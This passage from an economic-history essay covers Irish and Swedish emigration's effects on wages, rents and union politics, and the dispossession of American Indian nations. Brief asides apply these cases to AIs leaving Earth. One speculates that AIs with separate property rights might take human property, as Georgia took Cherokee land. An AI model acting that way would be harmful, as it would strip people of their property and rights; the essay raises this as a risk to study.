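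The version with mobile capital is probably nearer to the truth. Ireland was part of the United Kingdom, and an Irish government commission later remarked that Irish projects had to compete for money with opportunities throughout the world. If so, emigration reduced investment in Ireland, because some factories that would have employed the emigrants never opened. In this version, emigration raised wages by about 6% to 12% and lowered rents by 28% to 49%. Even this smaller wage effect is sensitive to the data. With an alternative estimate of Irish industrial output, the farm wage would have been 6% lower without emigration, rather than 11%.

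This distinction could matter a great deal for humans on an Earth that AIs were leaving. If investors could fund industry in space, they would have less reason to fund equipment for human workers on Earth, so much of any gain in wages could disappear. Land cannot be moved to space, so a fall in rents would be more dependable than a rise in pay.

### How much of the rise was due to emigration?

Real farm wages rose by about 1.07% a year between 1858 and 1908. Boyer and colleagues estimate that without emigration they would have risen by 0.39% to 0.96% a year across their four cases, so emigration accounts for between a tenth and nearly two-thirds of the growth. If capital was mobile, emigration accounts for at most about a fifth.

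Other economists think the smaller figures are right. Geary and Stark (2002), in *Examining Ireland's Post-famine Economic Growth Performance*, estimated output in each country of the United Kingdom at every census from 1861 to 1911. They found that output per worker grew faster in Ireland than in Britain, and attributed most of this to capital accumulation and total factor productivity, which means getting more output from the same land, labour and capital. Begley, Geary and Stark (2020), in *Occupational structure in Ireland in the nineteenth century*, likewise attribute only part of the growth to emigration. The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Boyer and colleagues argue that Ireland's wage growth "owes much" to the shrinking labour force, but that is only clearly so if capital could not move. The explanations also overlap, because capital per worker rises when workers leave,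 even if nobody invests anything.

Ireland's catching up with Britain is easier to credit to emigration. Irish farm wages gained 14 percentage points on British ones between 1858 and 1908. Without emigration, they would have gained 6 to 10 points if capital was mobile, or at most 2 points if it was fixed, and in that case they might have fallen further behind. But British workers were emigrating too, which raised British wages, so emigration narrowed the gap by less than these figures imply.

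### The pessimists

The historian Joseph Lee thought the improvement was partly an illusion. By his estimate, Irish national income grew by about 0.5% a year, the slowest rate in Europe, and income per head rose faster only because of the "artificial impact of the disappearance of the poorest quarter of the population". If four families earn £10, £20, £30 and £40 a year, their average income is £25. If the poorest family dies or emigrates, the average rises to £30, although the other three earn the same as before.

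This is a good objection to income per head, and it applies to some other signs of progress too. The share of families in the two worst classes of housing fell from 63% in 1861 to 29% fifty years later, but if the people in the worst cabins left, that alone would explain part of the fall. The objection is weaker against the wage figures. A farm labourer's weekly pay is not an average over rich and poor, so if it bought more in 1900 than in 1860, somebody who did that job was better off.

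David Fitzpatrick doubted the wage gains themselves, arguing that emigration from the poorest districts was seldom enough to end underemployment there and that pay rose "only slowly and unevenly" for those who had work. Weekly wage rates don't account for the weeks in which a labourer found no work. Boyer and colleagues also used only four occupations, which leave out most workers. Begley, Geary and Stark, in *Convergence in the pre-1914 Atlantic economy*, estimated an average wage for all wage earners between 1881 and 1911. They found that a few occupations caught up quickly with Britain, but that wages in general caught up more slowly than earlier studies had found. The doubling of farm wages is evidence of relief, but it probably overstates how much life improved for the average Irish worker.

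### Did the best people leave?

Irish writers also worried that the most capable people were leaving. In 1914 C. H. Oldham described the result as "a perpetual survival of the unfittest", and a later comparison likened Ireland to a farmer who exports his best cattle and breeds from the rest. If this was right, those who stayed would have lost more than the wage figures show, because fewer capable people would have been left to start businesses or run things.

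Gomellini and Ó Gráda report evidence on skills that mostly goes against this. Individual census records show that emigrants in the early twentieth century came mainly from farming households and from homes headed by less literate men in poorer parts of the country. An official inquiry in the 1950s found that most emigrants had worked in agriculture or had been unemployed and unskilled. On the other side, early Irish emigrants to Australia were much more likely to be able to read than people of the same age who stayed at home. Censuses also don't measure ambition or willingness to take risks, so the pessimists could still be right about those.

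Emigration may also have made those who stayed better educated. A young person who might leave had a reason to learn to read and to speak English, and many who prepared to go never went. In the 1820s school attendance seems to have been highest in the counties with the most emigration, and later, when emigration from the west increased, literacy there rose sharply. The state also began paying for elementary schools in the 1830s, so emigration can't be the only cause.

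The same incentive helped drive out the Irish language. About half the population spoke it in the late eighteenth century. From 1800 to the Famine, between one-fifth and two-fifths of young people in nine of the thirty-two counties switched to English, and by the 1920s only Donegal and Galway still had large Irish-speaking communities. Gomellini and Ó Gráda say that most speakers gave up the language without much sentiment because it was of little use to anyone who wanted to leave. Its decline was still a loss to the people who stayed, and wage indexes don't measure that loss.

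The emigrants' age probably mattered more than their talent. Most were young single adults, so Irish families had fed and schooled workers who then spent their working lives elsewhere. Emigrants in North America repaid some of that cost by sending home about £1 million a year between the Famine and the mid-1880s, or about 1% of Irish national income. Perhaps one in ten of those who crossed the Atlantic came home for good.

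### Who ended up with the land

Falling rents help only tenants, and in 1870 almost all Irish farmers were tenants. According to the Irish Farmers Journal's *Ireland's land questions*, just 3% of the people who occupied farmland owned it. By 1916, 63% did. Resentment of the landlords went back to the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when the English crown confiscated Irish land and settled much of it with newcomers. Many of the tenants were descended from earlier occupants who had lost their land.

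Transferring the land took political action as well as emigration. Tenants organised and withheld rent, their representatives in Parliament pressed for reform, and Parliament passed a series of laws. According to the historian Tonge, the first steps were an 1870 act that restricted evictions and let tenants borrow two-thirds of the price of their farms from the state, and an 1881 act that gave them "fair rent, free sale and fixity of tenure". Roughly, this meant that a court could set the rent, a departing tenant could sell his interest in the farm, and a landlord could not evict a tenant who paid his rent.

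Few farms changed hands at first. By 1900 purchases had almost stopped because the landlords willing to sell had already done so (Cosgrove, 2010). The Wyndham Act of 1903 revived sales by offering tenants cheaper loans and paying landlords a bonus to sell. By 1914 tenants had bought about 256,735 holdings, covering 9.2 million acres, for just over £82 million, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *The Irish land question*. The new owners' yearly repayments were lower than their old rents.

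Most of the wage growth happened before most of these sales, so for decades labourers and tenants who could bargain for lower rents gained from emigration, while landlords lost. Labourers without a farm had nothing to buy when the sales came, and younger sons and daughters who would not inherit one kept leaving. A farmer who now owned his land and hired help no longer gained when they left, because their departure raised the wages he had to pay and lowered the value of his fields.

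## Emigration and wages in seventeen countries, with Sweden in detail

Taylor and Williamson estimated how much emigration changed wages in twelve European countries, of which Ireland was the extreme case, and how much immigration changed them in Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and the United States.

They begin by overstating the scale of emigration, writing that about 10 Europeans per thousand left each year over the nineteenth century. Their own totals work out at about 1.7 per thousand. A rate of 10 would have meant nearly 300 million emigrants, not 50 million. The mistake does not affect their estimates, which use each country's own migration records. Between 1870 and 1910 the average country among the twelve lost 2.6 people per thousand a year, after subtracting those who came back. Ireland lost 10.1, Italy 6.5, Sweden 3.8, Great Britain 2.0 and France almost none, while Belgium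 gained people.

### From emigrants to missing workers

To estimate wages in 1910 without any net migration after 1870, Taylor and Williamson turn the number of emigrants into a number of missing workers, and then work out how far wages would have had to fall for employers to hire those workers too. This depends on the elasticity of labour demand, the percentage by which employers cut the labour they use when wages rise by 1%. Their formulas are

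elasticity = 0.62 / (1 − labour's share of income)

fall in the wage = missing share of the workforce / elasticity.

The 0.62, estimated from wages and output in fourteen countries over four decades, measures how easily employers can use machines and land in place of workers.

Sweden's recorded net loss was about 4.2 people per thousand each year. Officials often missed people who came back, so Taylor and Williamson reduce the figure by a tenth, to 3.78. Most emigrants were young adults, so they treat an emigrant as 1.65 times as likely to work as the average resident. They also count each working emigrant as 0.8 of an average worker, because immigrants in the United States usually started in the worst jobs. Multiplying 3.78 by 1.65 and 0.8 gives a loss of 5.0 workers per thousand a year, and after forty years the workforce is 18% smaller than it would have been without emigration.

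Swedish labour earned about 65% of the country's income, which makes the elasticity about 1.75. Dividing 18% by 1.75 gives 10%, so a Swedish worker in 1910 would have earned about 10% less if nobody had left. This slightly understates the effect, because if emigration made the workforce 18% smaller, returning the emigrants would make it 22% larger and, at the same elasticity, lower the wage by 11%.

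| | Effect of migration on the workforce, 1870–1910 | Real wage in 1910 without migration | Income per head in 1910 without migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | −41% | −31% | −10% |
| Italy | −29% | −23% | −8% |
| Norway | −22% | −12% | −2% |
| Sweden | −18% | −10% | −2% |
| Denmark | −12% | −9% | −3% |
| Great Britain | −10% | −7% | −2% |
| Germany | −3% | −3% | −1% |
| France | 0% | 0% | 0% |
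| United States | +21% | +12% | +3% |
| Australia | +37% | +22% | +6% |
| Canada | +39% | +25% | +7% |
| Argentina | +75% | +36% | +7% |

On these figures, relief was large in Ireland and Italy, modest in Scandinavia and Britain, and negligible in Germany and France, where few people left. Workers in the five receiving countries earned 96% more than Europeans in 1870 and 79% more in 1910. Taylor and Williamson estimate that without migration the 1910 gap would have been 134%.

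### Why income per head barely moved

Emigration removed 14% of Sweden's population and 18% of its labour. Because labour earned 65% of income, this loss of labour lowered output by about 12%. Output fell slightly less than population, so income per head rose by only about 2%.

The gain is this small because the emigrants took their own output with them and, being mostly of working age, left behind more children and old people for each remaining worker. Wages still rise by 10%, but as in the farming district with the 900 workers, most of that increase comes out of what the owners of land and capital would have earned.

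The 2% gain could even be a small loss. If Swedish emigrants had been as productive as the average worker, instead of 0.8 times as productive, emigration would have raised wages by nearly 13% and slightly lowered income per head. Other studies find a larger gain. Taylor and Williamson mention a 1989 Norwegian study in which emigration raised income per head by 6%, three times their own figure for Norway.

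Hatton (2010) points out in *The Cliometrics of International Migration*, a survey of the quantitative research, that the average landowner was richer than the average labourer. Emigration therefore reduced inequality in Europe and increased it in the countries where the emigrants settled.

### How far to trust the wage figures

The 1994 figures come from a working paper, and the version Taylor and Williamson published in 1997 has smaller ones. According to the 1997 estimates, as Hatton reports them, without migration wages in 1910 would have been 24% lower in Ireland, 22% lower in Italy, 5% lower in Great Britain and 2% lower in Germany. They would have been 27% higher in Argentina, 17% higher in Australia and 9% higher in the United States. Hatton doesn't give a figure for Sweden.

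The change seems to come mainly from replacing the 0.62 with 1. In 1994 Taylor and Williamson estimated this number at 0.22, 0.62 or 0.87, depending on the equation, and used the middle estimate. In the published version they assumed 1, which makes it easier for employers to replace missing workers. With the other 1994 inputs unchanged, the Swedish wage effect is 29% at 0.22, 10% at 0.62, 7% at 0.87 and 6% at 1. I would put little weight on the 29%, but the choice among the other three values matters nearly as much as anything known about the emigrants.

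Hatton stresses that this method, like most of the others, assumes that employers pay less when workers are more plentiful. Under that assumption emigration must raise wages, so the calculation estimates how much they rise but does not test whether they do.

Actual wages offer a rough check. Between 1870 and 1910, real wages rose faster in each of the six European countries with the most emigration than in any of the six with the least. They rose by 257% in Sweden, 175% in Denmark, 150% in Norway, 92% in Italy, 86% in Ireland and 52% in Great Britain, compared with 50% in Germany, 45% in Belgium and 2% in Spain. But Ireland's emigration rate was nearly three times Sweden's, and its wages rose only a third as much. Four of the six high-emigration countries were also among the five poorest of the twelve in 1870, and poor countries can grow fast by copying what richer ones do. Portugal, the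 other country in that poorest group, had little emigration, and its wages rose by 31%.

Hatton and Williamson's *What Drove the Mass Migrations from Europe in the Late Nineteenth Century?* (1992) reports that in most countries emigration rose steeply for some decades, stayed high and then fell. It rose mainly because more children had been born and had survived about twenty years earlier, so more young adults were looking for work. It fell mainly because wages at home were catching up. In a later study the same economists found that about half of any excess of births eventually went into emigration, and that raising home wages by 10% relative to wages overseas cut emigration by about 1.3 people per thousand a year. This pattern fits the safety valve metaphor well, since more people left when pressure was high and fewer when it eased. Kevin O'Rourke, an economic historian quoted in Croaking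 Cassandra's *Immigration, convergence and history* (2015), called European emigration "an invaluable safety valve", but added that poverty at first kept people in the poorest regions from leaving.

Taylor and Williamson also leave out births in two ways, which bias their estimate in opposite directions. They add back the emigrants but not the children the emigrants had overseas, many of whom would have been workers in Europe by 1910. They also assume that nobody at home had more children because others had left. If births had replaced half of the emigrants, as in one estimate for Ireland, the Swedish wage effect would drop from 10% to about 5%. Williamson, O'Rourke and Hatton (1993), in *Mass Migration, Commodity Market Integration and Real Wage Convergence*, think that wages had little effect on how many children people had in this period, which would make replacement small. Their evidence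 comes mostly from the countries that received migrants.

### When money leaves too

The largest omission is capital, which Europeans were investing overseas on a huge scale in the same decades. Taylor and Williamson guess, on evidence they call tentative, that investment following the migrants may have cancelled as much as two-thirds of migration's effect on wage gaps between countries.

In 1994 they calculated that migration accounted for 168% of the convergence in real wages among the seventeen countries. A figure above 100% means wages would have moved apart without migration. The published version lowered the estimate to 125% with capital fixed and, according to Hatton, to 70% if investors could move their money freely.

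Using a model of the whole British economy, similar to the one for Ireland, Williamson and colleagues estimated that without emigration after 1870 the workforce would have been 16% larger in 1910. If capital had not moved in response, wages would have been 12.2% lower and the return on capital 12.7% higher. If investors had responded to that higher return by keeping more of their money at home, wages would have been only 6.6% lower. Allowing capital to move makes an even bigger difference for the United States, where it cuts the estimated effect of immigration on wages from 34% to 9%. For Argentina, Hatton reports that the effect hardly depends on capital, with estimates of 27% and 25%.

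The 6.6% is close to Taylor and Williamson's 7% for Britain largely by coincidence. They kept capital fixed, which makes their estimate too high, and left out the emigrants' children, which makes it too low. Without the children, the missing British workers come to 10% of the workforce instead of 16%.

Both British figures include only the foreign investment that emigration caused. Between 1870 and 1910, emigration slowed the growth of the British workforce by about 0.4 percentage points a year, while investment abroad slowed the growth of the British capital stock by more than 2 points. Only about 45% of that investment went to North America, Australia and New Zealand, where nearly all the emigrants went. In the model with freely moving capital, emigration explains at most a quarter of a point of the slowdown in capital growth. Investors sent most of the money abroad for other reasons, and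 Williamson and colleagues suggest that the new countries' abundant natural resources were one of them.

So emigration probably raised British wages by about 7% to 14% (the same estimates, measured from the lower wage). It is less clear whether the frontier as a whole raised them, because it also drew away money that might have bought equipment for British workers. Williamson and colleagues estimate that the outflows of people and money together cut the growth of capital per worker by almost three-quarters. That probably exaggerates the frontier's share, since some of the money would have gone to other foreign countries anyway. The interest also came back to Britain, though mostly to people who did not live on wages.

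If space attracted investment in its own right, as good land did, human workers on Earth could lose equipment faster than they lost competitors as AIs left.

### Cheap grain

Food also came back from the frontier. Williamson and colleagues report that grain cost 60% more in Liverpool than in Chicago in 1870, but only 14% more in 1912, after railways and steamships made transport cheaper. The gap for meat and animal fats fell from 93% to 18%. In their model, the convergence of prices for food, iron and textiles raised British real wages by 19% between 1870 and 1910. The gain is 14% if they allow for higher wages at home reducing emigration. British land rents halved.

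On these estimates trade did at least as much for British workers as emigration did. But not everyone gained equally. Britain let the grain in, while France, Germany and Italy put up tariffs to protect their farmers. Sweden did the same from 1888. Hatton describes a study by Bohlin and Larsson that found Swedish wages rose more slowly against land rents than earlier economists had thought, probably because of the tariffs.

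Economists disagree about how much trade mattered overall. Taylor and Williamson thought it might explain up to a third of the convergence in wages. *Sources of Convergence in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Taylor 1996) gives trade little role and credits changes in the amounts of labour and capital in each country, but it explains output per worker rather than wages. Trade can raise a weaver's real wage by making bread cheaper, even if he weaves no more cloth, so both findings can be right.

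### How much of Sweden's rise was relief?

About 1.3 million Swedes emigrated between 1860 and 1920, most of them to the United States. That is about a quarter of the country's average population in those years, but Sweden still grew from 4.2 million people in 1870 to 5.4 million in 1910. According to a 1985 study by Urban Karlström, emigration in the 1870s and 1880s cut population growth by 44%.

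Most estimates of how much emigration raised Swedish wages are similar, though economists used different methods. Karlström's model of the whole economy gives a gain of 9% by 1890, Taylor and Williamson estimate 10% by 1910, and O'Rourke and Williamson (1995) estimate 12% for urban wages. Karlström's period is half as long as Taylor and Williamson's but includes about 60% of the net emigration. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three assume that fewer workers means higher pay and, in their main estimates, that capital stayed where it was. If investment abroad had cancelled half to two-thirds of the gain, as in Britain and the United States, Swedish wages would have risen by 3% to 6%.

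All of these figures are small next to the actual rise in Swedish wages. On an index that sets the British wage of 1905 at 100, Swedish pay rose from 28 in 1870 to 100 in 1910. Taylor and Williamson estimate that it would have reached 90 without emigration, so emigration accounts for 10 of the 72 points. In 1870 German workers earned about twice as much as Swedish workers. By 1910 Swedish workers earned 15% more than German workers, and they would still have earned 6% more if nobody had emigrated.

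Jonas Ljungberg compared Swedish counties instead of modelling the country as a whole. Hatton reports Ljungberg's finding that emigration explained about half of the rise in wages across counties between 1870 and 1910, far more than in the national models. Hatton warns that such comparisons can be a poor guide to a whole country because workers move between counties. When people leave one county for America, workers from other counties can take their jobs, so the comparison misses some of the wage gain. That would make Ljungberg's estimate too low. It could be too high if the counties that people left were poor ones that were catching up anyway. In either case, the estimate does not show that emigration explains half of the increase in the average Swedish wage.

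### Frost, ports and unions

Emigration may also have helped those who stayed by strengthening their position against employers and local elites. The economist Albert Hirschman predicted the opposite in 1970, arguing that if the most dissatisfied people leave, fewer remain to complain and those in power have less reason to change anything. Nordhoff and Rochester had made similar points about the American West.

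Karadja and Prawitz (2016), in *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, tested this by comparing Swedish municipalities. A simple comparison would mislead, because places with a lot of emigration may have already been poorer or more rebellious. They needed a cause of emigration that varied between places and had no other connection to later politics, so they used the weather. Unusually cold years ruined Swedish harvests in the 1860s (May 1867 was the coldest May on record), and mass emigration began soon after. Nearly 1% of the population left in 1869 alone.

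To isolate emigration's effect on local politics, Karadja and Prawitz combined frost with distance from a port. Neither was enough alone, because a famine could change a place's politics in many ways and places near a port differ from remote ones in other respects. They measured frosts during the growing seasons of 1864 to 1867 and each municipality's distance to the nearer of the two main emigration ports, then tested whether frost increased emigration more where the port was closer. It did, and the difference lasted for fifty years because the first emigrants sent home letters and tickets. In the early 1880s, about half of Swedish emigrants travelled on tickets bought by someone in America.

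In municipalities with more emigration for this reason, more people joined unions and the Social Democratic Party from 1900 onwards. More workers took part in the general strike of 1909, which involved 300,000 people nationwide. Turnout and the left-wing vote were higher in the national elections from 1911 to 1921. Local governments also spent more per head on welfare, both before and after Sweden introduced democracy in 1919. The earlier spending is more telling because it was presumably a concession by the rich. Until 1919 a wealthy resident could have as many as 40 votes in local elections, so the poor could not have outvoted the rich.

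Karadja and Prawitz checked several other explanations. Frosts outside the growing season had no effect on emigration or politics. The municipalities did not become more industrial or attract more people from elsewhere in Sweden. Membership of free churches and temperance lodges, which had strong American links, did not rise, as it might have if emigrants had sent home American ideas. If mostly conservative people had left, those who stayed would have been more left-wing, but they calculate that even a very lopsided departure could not explain the whole effect on voting.

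The design still assumes that frost near a port affected later politics only by making people emigrate, which nobody can test fully. A bad harvest might, for example, have brought relief committees or new employers to places with good transport. *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (Pettersson-Lidbom 2022), a comment on the paper of the same title, reopened the question of whether the link is causal. The original paper's findings are good evidence against Hirschman's prediction for Sweden, but they depend on one set of frosts in one country.

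### The option to leave

Uppsala University's *Emigration also affects those who stay behind* suggests that emigration led workers who stayed to join unions because contacts in America gave them a better negotiating position with their employers. A summary of the research on a World Bank blog explains that joining a union was risky because an employer could fire or blacklist a member. The risk mattered less to someone who had somewhere else to go.

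Suppose a sawmill worker earns 100 a year and expects that joining the union will raise his pay by 8. There is a one-in-five chance that his employer will find out and blacklist him, which would leave him with casual work at 40. His expected loss is a fifth of 60, or 12, so he stays out. Then his brother in Minnesota offers to send him a ticket. Allowing for the journey and homesickness, he thinks a life there would be worth 80 to him. His expected loss falls to a fifth of 20, or 4, and he joins. The offer makes it worth the risk to press for higher pay, even if he never uses the ticket and his employer never learns of it.

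Turner had made nearly the same argument about western land, but his critics thought workers' threat to leave was empty because poor workers couldn't afford to set up a farm. Swedish workers needed only a ticket and a job on arrival, and relatives often supplied both.

Swedish landowners and officials took the threat of emigration seriously. Members of parliament from counties with high emigration proposed measures against it as early as 1869. Most provincial governors thought emigration harmed the country. Some suggested making it harder to leave, while others wanted to help landless farmers buy small plots. Landowners complained of a shortage of labour, and others worried about losing young men who would have served in the army. Parliament never closed the border. A public commission reported in 21 volumes in 1913 and recommended political reforms that would give ordinary people a reason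 to stay. Gunnar Myrdal, writing in 1944 about Black Americans who left the South, likewise thought their departure was one of the surest ways to make white Southerners more considerate of those who remained.

This evidence does not show whether unions grew because labourers had the option to leave or because labour had become scarce. A landowner who has lost a fifth of his labourers finds it harder to replace a troublemaker, even if none of those who remain could ever get to America. Karadja and Prawitz favour the explanation that the option to leave gave workers bargaining power, but scarcity would also produce more unions in the same municipalities.

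If some AIs left Earth, scarcer AI labour could help human workers, as scarcer farmhands helped the workers who stayed in Sweden. But those Swedes also gained because they could have emigrated too, and most humans would not be able to move to an AI settlement in space. The AIs that remained on Earth would be able to, which would help them if they bargained with humans over their terms.

Swedes could emigrate in large numbers until the 1920s, when the United States introduced immigration quotas. Membership of the labour movement was still higher in the high-emigration municipalities until at least 1940, and Karadja and Prawitz find that those places continued to vote further to the left between 1998 and 2014.

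## How American Indian nations lost the land that settlers called free

Many of the Swedes who left after the frosts of the 1860s went to farm in Minnesota. The Dakota had signed away most of the state's southern half under heavy pressure in 1851, and after a war in 1862 Congress ordered them out of what remained. The land Turner called free was free to settlers because their government had already taken it from Native nations. According to Randell's *Dams and Tribal Land Loss in the United States*, colonists and then the federal government acquired more than two billion acres from Native nations, and dams have since flooded some of what was left.

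### Disease, and why numbers did not recover

Nobody knows how many people lived north of Mexico when Europeans arrived. *Native American Demographic and Tribal Survival into the Twenty-first Century* (Thornton, 2005) compares the main estimates. James Mooney's figure of 1.15 million was standard until 1966, when Henry Dobyns proposed 9.8 to 12.25 million, which he later raised to 18 million. Most scholars now think Mooney's figure is too low and Dobyns's too high, and Thornton's own estimate is slightly more than 7 million. The low point, around 1900, is better known, at about 375,000 people, some 250,000 of them in the United States. The population therefore fell by two-thirds on Mooney's estimate and by about 95% on Thornton's.

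Smallpox, measles, influenza and other diseases that arrived with Europeans and Africans caused much of the fall. Around 1630 an epidemic struck a band on the upper Connecticut River, and William Bradford, a leader of Plymouth colony, estimated that 950 of its 1,000 people died. According to American Indian's *The Plague Apocalypse Is Us*, Bradford's account suggests that so many died partly because everyone fell sick at once and nobody could light a fire or fetch water.

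Jared Diamond and others have explained the collapse mainly by "virgin soil", the idea that people with no earlier exposure to these diseases had little defence against them. Bunk, a history website, recounts that Indigenous scholars long contested this explanation but few people paid attention. Paul Kelton's book on smallpox among the Cherokee puts much of the blame on British and American armies, which took the land people needed to feed themselves. McMillen (2015), in *McMillen on Kelton, 'Cherokee Medicine, Colonial Germs'*, finds the case convincing and suggests it holds throughout the Americas.

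One epidemic should not keep a population small for centuries, because it leaves the survivors with more land each, and by Malthus's reasoning they should then have more children and lose fewer of them. A people that lost half its number and then grew by 1% a year would regain its old size in 70 years. In America, repeated epidemics interrupted this recovery, and so did the loss of fields and hunting grounds, which took away the extra land each survivor would have had. Thornton quotes Meister, who wrote in 1976 that disease could keep reducing numbers because Indians "had been driven from their land".

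The Navajo are a suggestive exception. The army interned them in the 1860s but let them return to part of their homeland in 1868, when they numbered perhaps 10,000. By about 2000 the Navajo Nation had 241,054 enrolled members. This is only one case, and the Navajo kept the land partly because it was dry and few settlers wanted it.

### One lawful buyer

European governments generally accepted that Indians had some rights to their land, but agreed among themselves that whichever nation "discovered" a region had the sole right to buy land there. In *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Supreme Court's Cherokee decision of 1832, Marshall insisted that this rule bound only the Europeans who had agreed to it, and that Indians remained free to refuse to sell. But an Indian nation that wanted to sell could not seek competing bids. From 1820 the United States charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre for public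 land, for which it had often paid Indians a few cents an acre.

For a long time Indians also had leverage because rival powers wanted them as allies. The English, French and Spanish fought each other in America and bought Indian alliances with presents, and Marshall thought their wars gave the neighbouring nations "importance and security". Congress was just as anxious for Indian friendship during the Revolution. Indians lost this leverage as the rivals left. France gave up its mainland colonies in 1763, and Britain stopped backing Indian resistance after the War of 1812. Marshall noticed the change in the first American treaty with the Cherokee, signed at Hopewell in 1785, where the United States took "a higher tone" because it no longer needed peace so badly.

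A treaty of sale often followed a nation's defeat in war. In 1814 General Andrew Jackson beat one faction of the Creek nation and made the whole nation give up more than 20 million acres, including land that belonged to Creeks who had fought on his side.

Governments sometimes tried to hold settlers back. In 1763 the British king reserved the country beyond the Appalachians for Indians and ordered settlers to leave it. Nine years later his commander in America, Thomas Gage, had to order out people who had settled there anyway. The Hopewell treaty allowed the Cherokee to punish any American who stayed on their land for more than six months. But settlers kept coming, fights followed, and officials found it easier to buy or conquer the disputed land than to send soldiers against their own citizens.

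### The Cherokee, from treaty to removal

The Cherokee had better legal protection than most nations and used it skilfully, but the United States had made two promises that were hard to keep together. Its treaties with the Cherokee guaranteed their land. In 1802 it also promised Georgia, in return for its western land claims, that it would buy out the Indians remaining in the state as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms.

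By adopting a constitution in 1827, the Cherokee declared that nobody could move them without their consent. Georgia's legislature responded by annexing their land, abolishing their government and courts, and setting up a process for giving the land to white citizens. It also created an armed guard, partly to protect the gold mines there. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president negotiate treaties exchanging eastern land for land in the West. The act passed comfortably in the Senate but by only 102 votes to 97 in the House.

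The Cherokee sued Georgia, but in 1831 the Supreme Court held that it had no jurisdiction because they were a "domestic dependent nation" rather than a foreign one. Georgia then accidentally gave them a second chance in court. To get rid of missionaries who were helping the Cherokee, it required white people living in the Cherokee Nation to have a state licence. Samuel Worcester, a missionary from Vermont, refused to get one, and a Georgia court sentenced him to four years of hard labour. Because he was an American citizen, he could appeal to the Supreme Court.

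The Cherokee Nation paid Worcester's lawyers, and in 1832 the Court ruled for him. Marshall wrote that the nation was a distinct community on its own territory, where Georgia's laws "can have no force". Georgia ignored the ruling and kept Worcester in prison, and President Jackson did not enforce it. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, Jackson told a friend that the decision "has fell still born" and could not make Georgia yield. The article also calls the famous remark that Marshall had made his decision and could now enforce it a misquotation. Under pressure from the governor, their mission board and their own lawyers, Worcester and a fellow missionary, Elizur Butler, accepted pardons in January 1833.

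In 1835 a minority of Cherokee signed a treaty at New Echota that exchanged their homeland for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. Principal Chief John Ross and most of the nation opposed it. The Senate ratified it by 31 votes to 15, and one vote fewer would have defeated it. The army began rounding up the Cherokee in May 1838. Historian Jeffrey Ostler estimates in *Trails of Tears, Plural* (Humanities, 2024) that about 2,000 of 19,000 died in detention camps that summer, and that another 2,000 to 3,000 died on the journey or soon after it. The National Park Service's *What Happened on the Trail of Tears* calls the total unknown but gives an estimate of over 4,000 by Butler, a doctor who travelled with the Cherokee.

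The courts had upheld Cherokee title, but enforcing it was up to elected officials. Georgia's white citizens voted for the governor, the legislature and, in effect, the president, and the Cherokee had no vote. Abolishing the Cherokee courts also let the state make life intolerable for people who would not sell. The Cherokee lost the right to refuse once the Senate could treat a treaty signed by a minority as binding on the whole nation.

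Cherokee removal is a problem for the argument that AIs with property rights would leave human property alone because robbing humans would undermine a system the AIs valued. Georgians' own deeds were as safe after 1838 as before. The law treated Indian title as a separate category of ownership, which only the government could buy, so taking Cherokee farms set no precedent for taking a planter's farm. Humans would be safer if AIs held the same kind of deed as humans and depended on the same courts.

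### Removal did not end in the West

Fewer than a quarter of the people removed were Cherokee. Ostler counts about 88,000 people from northern and southern nations whom the United States forced west of the Mississippi in the 1830s and 1840s, and estimates that 12,000 to 17,000 of them died in the process.

The Sauks and Mesquakies, allied nations in Illinois, were forced from their land four times. In 1832 several hundred of them fled from the army into Wisconsin under the Sauk leader Black Hawk. Soldiers caught them trying to cross the Mississippi, fired from a steamboat on rafts and swimmers, and killed about 260. The government then moved the two nations across Iowa in stages, to a small reservation in Kansas in 1846, and to Oklahoma after the Civil War. Their population fell from 6,500 in 1830 to 1,280 in 1860, an average of more than 5% a year. Ostler attributes the decline mostly to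 hunger, exposure and disease that followed the moves.

People already lived where the government sent the eastern nations. In 1825, anticipating the removals, the government made the Osages give up all their land except a strip of southern Kansas. The Osages stayed in their villages in Oklahoma until the Cherokee arrived. The Osage population had been stable until then, but fell from between 5,000 and 6,000 to 3,500 by 1857.

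Ostler doubts that a few more votes in the House would have prevented this. Most white opponents of the Removal Act objected to Georgia's bullying but expected the Cherokee to eventually move west voluntarily, and only the Cherokee themselves opposed leaving on any terms.

### California and the reservations

In California, the United States bought hardly any land from Indians. About 150,000 Indians lived there when American forces arrived in 1846, and gold miners began arriving in large numbers in 1848. By 1870 about 30,000 Indians were left. The historian Benjamin Madley has counted roughly 9,500 to 16,000 killings of Indians by settlers, militias and soldiers from 1846 to 1873. Those killings account for around a tenth of the population decline. Hunger, disease and forced labour probably account for most of the rest, though the killing made it harder to find food or a safe place to live.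 California's legislature and Congress repaid militias for their expeditions. Federal agents negotiated 18 treaties in 1851 and 1852 that would have reserved land for Indians, but the Senate rejected all of them.

Elsewhere, from the 1850s onwards, the government pressed nations to accept reservations, smaller areas that a treaty or an order set aside for them. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills to the Lakota Sioux and required the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men for any further sale. Prospectors found gold there in 1874. Congress withheld the Lakota's food rations until they gave up the hills, and took the land in 1877 with signatures from about a tenth of the men. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Lakota have refused because they want the land.

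### Allotment

Indian nations still held 138 million acres in 1887. That year Congress passed the Dawes Act, which broke up reservations into family farms. According to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, a head of household was originally allotted 160 acres, the same as a homesteader's claim, and a child 40. The government held each farm in trust for 25 years and then gave the owner an ordinary deed. It declared the remaining land surplus, bought it and sold it to settlers.

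Under this formula, the fewer Indians there were, the more land the government could take. With about 250,000 Indians in the country, it could have given 160 acres to every man, woman and child and used only 40 million acres. The other 98 million would have been surplus.

The government had allotted 118 of 213 reservations by 1934, when Congress ended the policy. FEMA puts the remaining land at 48 million acres. The encyclopedia entry *Dawes General Allotment Act* gives 52 million, which is consistent with the loss of more than 86 million acres reported in the National Library of Medicine's *1887*. By either figure, Indians lost more than 60% of their land in 47 years.

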